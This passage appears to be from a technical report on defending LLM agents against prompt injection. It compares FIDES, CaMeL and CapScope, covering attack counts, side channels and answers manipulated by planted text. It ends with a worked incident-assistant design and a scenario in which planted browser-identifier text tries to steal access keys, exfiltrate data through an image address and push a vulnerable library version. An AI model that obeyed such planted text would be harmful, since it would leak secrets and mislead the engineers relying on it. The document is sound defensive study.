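With FIDES, the rules interfered much less with the agent's tasks in every category except travel, where they already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted conversation. Part of the loss in task completion occurred because GPT-4o, an old model, was confused by hidden values. With o1, a stronger model of that period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

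Keeping the loop can greatly increase token use. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a CaMeL-based design added 1.88 times the tokens an undefended agent used, and a FIDES-based one added 29.6 times. The FIDES-based design sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

FIDES guarantees that labelled data won't pass directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An attacker who can watch the agent's tool calls may still learn something from which calls it makes. Garby and colleagues found a related gap in CaMeL, which tries again after its rules block a plan. Whether the rules blocked a plan can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest. These leaks matter less if all the agent's queries stay inside the company, because an outsider can observe little.

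### CapScope: permissions set before the agent reads anything

CapScope limits permissions rather than tracking data. Before a coding agent opens any file, a model predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the user's request and the project's file names. Software sets these as a fixed upper limit on the agent's permissions and gives each helper agent only its share. For example, a helper that runs tests can't edit the program, so instructions planted in the test output can't make it do so.

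Bouras and colleagues tested this with qwen3.5-flash on five small repairs, with 75 runs for each arrangement. The agents carried out the attacker's action in 47 runs with no limits, 33 runs when all of them shared one set of permissions written for the task, and three runs with CapScope. The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope all came through AGENTS.md. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 72 without limits, but the average run took 316 seconds with CapScope, compared with 145 without limits.

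Under CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs. The software blocked nearly all of these actions, but the number proposed matters more for read-only agents, because an agent fooled as often could recommend the same change to a reviewer.

CapScope doesn't keep data confidential either. An agent can use permitted search commands to look at files outside its assigned folders, so an operator who wants to restrict reading needs a sandbox as well.

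### A permitted answer can still be false

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents, including the two-model arrangement and CaMeL's written program. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read outsiders' text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper works through ten example applications but reports no measurements of them.

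"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", which shares three authors with CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr), describes a limit of such designs. In one example, an assistant writes a program that reads the user's calendar and emails the day's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but the design cannot prevent it "from altering the content". A read-only agent produces only content, so this exception covers most of what an attacker would want from it, apart from leaks.

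Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a planted email makes the reader return an empty summary. They suggest a stricter rule that accepts only trusted values, but an agent that summarises customers' tickets has few of those. By default, FIDES also doesn't check the answer to the user, because it treats that answer as harmless. An operator can change this, but the labels would show only that the answer depends on outsiders' text, which is true of almost any answer about a public website.

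The way researchers score these systems hides the problem. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three. Elsewhere in the study, one of their reasons for discounting attacks was that an attack had only changed some text.

According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation also had two successful injections. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the file contained the attacker's payment request. CaMeL's developers consider such cases outside the threats it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews. Excluding such cases is fair when a system is meant only to control actions, but an attack success rate of zero is then weak evidence about false answers. AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses and the cover stories in Canale's tests change only what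 the model concludes.

Restricting the reader to short answers doesn't solve this either, as Pandey and Bhujang's tests of fixed labels showed. An intruder can succeed just by making the reader wrongly answer "no" when asked whether an alert needs an analyst.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in the design: output manipulation, side channels and trust in the first prompt. Trusting the first prompt makes sense when an engineer types it, but when a support ticket starts the investigation, the prompt may come from an outsider, and the planner would turn an attacker's words into a plan. The harness should start such investigations with a fixed request and pass the ticket to the reader as data.

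### Why open-ended diagnosis fits a fixed plan badly

Sending someone today's schedule takes the same steps whatever the calendar contains. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. Finding the cause of an outage is not data independent, because an engineer has to see the result of one query before writing the next. If the checkout errors mention timeouts, the engineer looks at the database. If the database has run out of connections, they check which program is holding them.

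Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks depend on data in this way, but over 40% of its banking and chat tasks do. A fixed plan would probably hurt a fault-finding agent's performance more than those office and travel results suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an assistant that queries databases, because a planning model that never receives the query results can't check whether they answer the question.

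CaMeL also has difficulty with written procedures. When a user asked it to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. Garby and colleagues found that this let two attacks succeed when CaMeL had no data rules. An operations team that tells an agent to "follow the runbook" (a written procedure for handling an incident) risks getting the same kind of program.

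A compromise is to let the reader choose each new query from an approved list. With eight queries on the list, each choice carries three bits (2³ = 8). Ten choices carry 30 bits, which allows about a billion different sequences of queries. An attacker might steer the agent through any of these sequences, but the operator has approved every query in them. The attacker could still steer the agent away from the one query that would expose a false claim, so ordinary code should always run the most important queries.

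### An incident assistant for the shop

The online shop could combine these ideas in an assistant that investigates checkout failures. Nobody has tested this combination, but each part addresses an attack described earlier.

1. **Queries.** When an alert arrives, ordinary code runs six fixed queries: errors per minute, the 20 latest failed requests, failures by browser identifier, recent software installations, database health and the payment service's status. The reader can then choose two more from an approved list.
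2. **Labelled evidence.** The harness numbers each result and records which query produced it and whether outsiders can write to it.
3. **Proposal form.** A reader model with no tools fills in the affected service, the type of cause, a recommended action and an explanation of up to 300 characters. The first three come from fixed lists that include "unknown".
4. **Evidence for every claim.** The reader must give the number of at least one result for each claim. Code rejects claims with no number and marks a claim as unconfirmed if outsiders could have written all its evidence.
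5. **Separate execution.** The assistant's account can't change anything or read customer records. If an engineer approves an action, another program carries it out under its own account. That program receives the action's name and target, but not the explanation.

The harness has to attach the labels itself because an attacker can write false ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which one planted line about a result's origin defeated a simple check in most of the runs that the check should have flagged. Tying each result to the query that produced it prevented this. The same paper warns that a single untrusted item can make an entire summary untrusted, so the form lists the evidence for each claim separately.

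Suppose the shop installed a new payment library at 09:00 on Monday. At 14:00 on Wednesday, an attacker sends several hundred failing checkout requests. In the browser identifier of each request, the attacker blames the new library, recommends a much older version with a known security flaw, and claims that the text comes from the shop's installation records. The attacker also tells the model to find access keys and put them in the address of an image. One of the resulting log entries is among the 20 that the reader receives, and the reader treats all of it as true.

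| What the planted text attempts | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve access keys | No approved query returns them, and the account can't read them | Blocked |
| Send data out in an image address | The form displays plain text, and the assistant can't make web requests | Blocked |
| Pass as an installation record | The label identifies it as a failed request, though the reader may still believe it | Partly blocked |
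| Install the much older version | The list of actions offers only a return to the previous version | Blocked |
| Name the library as the cause | "Recent software change" is on the list of causes | Remains |
| Cause an unnecessary return to the previous version | The assistant can recommend it, and an engineer has to reject it | Remains |
| Use up the engineer's time | Someone still has to read the proposal | Remains |

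The false cause might not get the "unconfirmed" mark, because the reader can cite the genuine record of Monday's installation, which outsiders can't write to. The record proves that the shop installed the library, but not that the library caused the errors. Code can check that evidence exists and who could have written it, but usually not whether it supports the claim.

It can compare times, however. The form could show that the errors began 53 hours after the installation, which should make an engineer doubtful. It could also show that a single browser identifier accounts for nearly all the failures. A patient attacker would wait for the next update, send the requests a few minutes after it, and vary the identifier. If that update fixed a security flaw, even returning to the previous version would help the attacker, so the list should exclude versions with known flaws.

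An attacker who wants to hide a fault would try to make the reader choose "no fault found". Code can catch the obvious cases by rejecting that answer while the error rate is above the alert level, but this check misses an intrusion that causes no errors.

The fixed queries will also miss some real faults. If a delivery company's certificate has expired and no query checks for that, the best available answer on the form is "unknown", and an engineer has to take over. The shop could give that engineer a less restricted agent to help find the fault. That agent should keep the same limited account and evidence labels, but its planner would read outsiders' text directly, so planted text could again influence which queries it runs.
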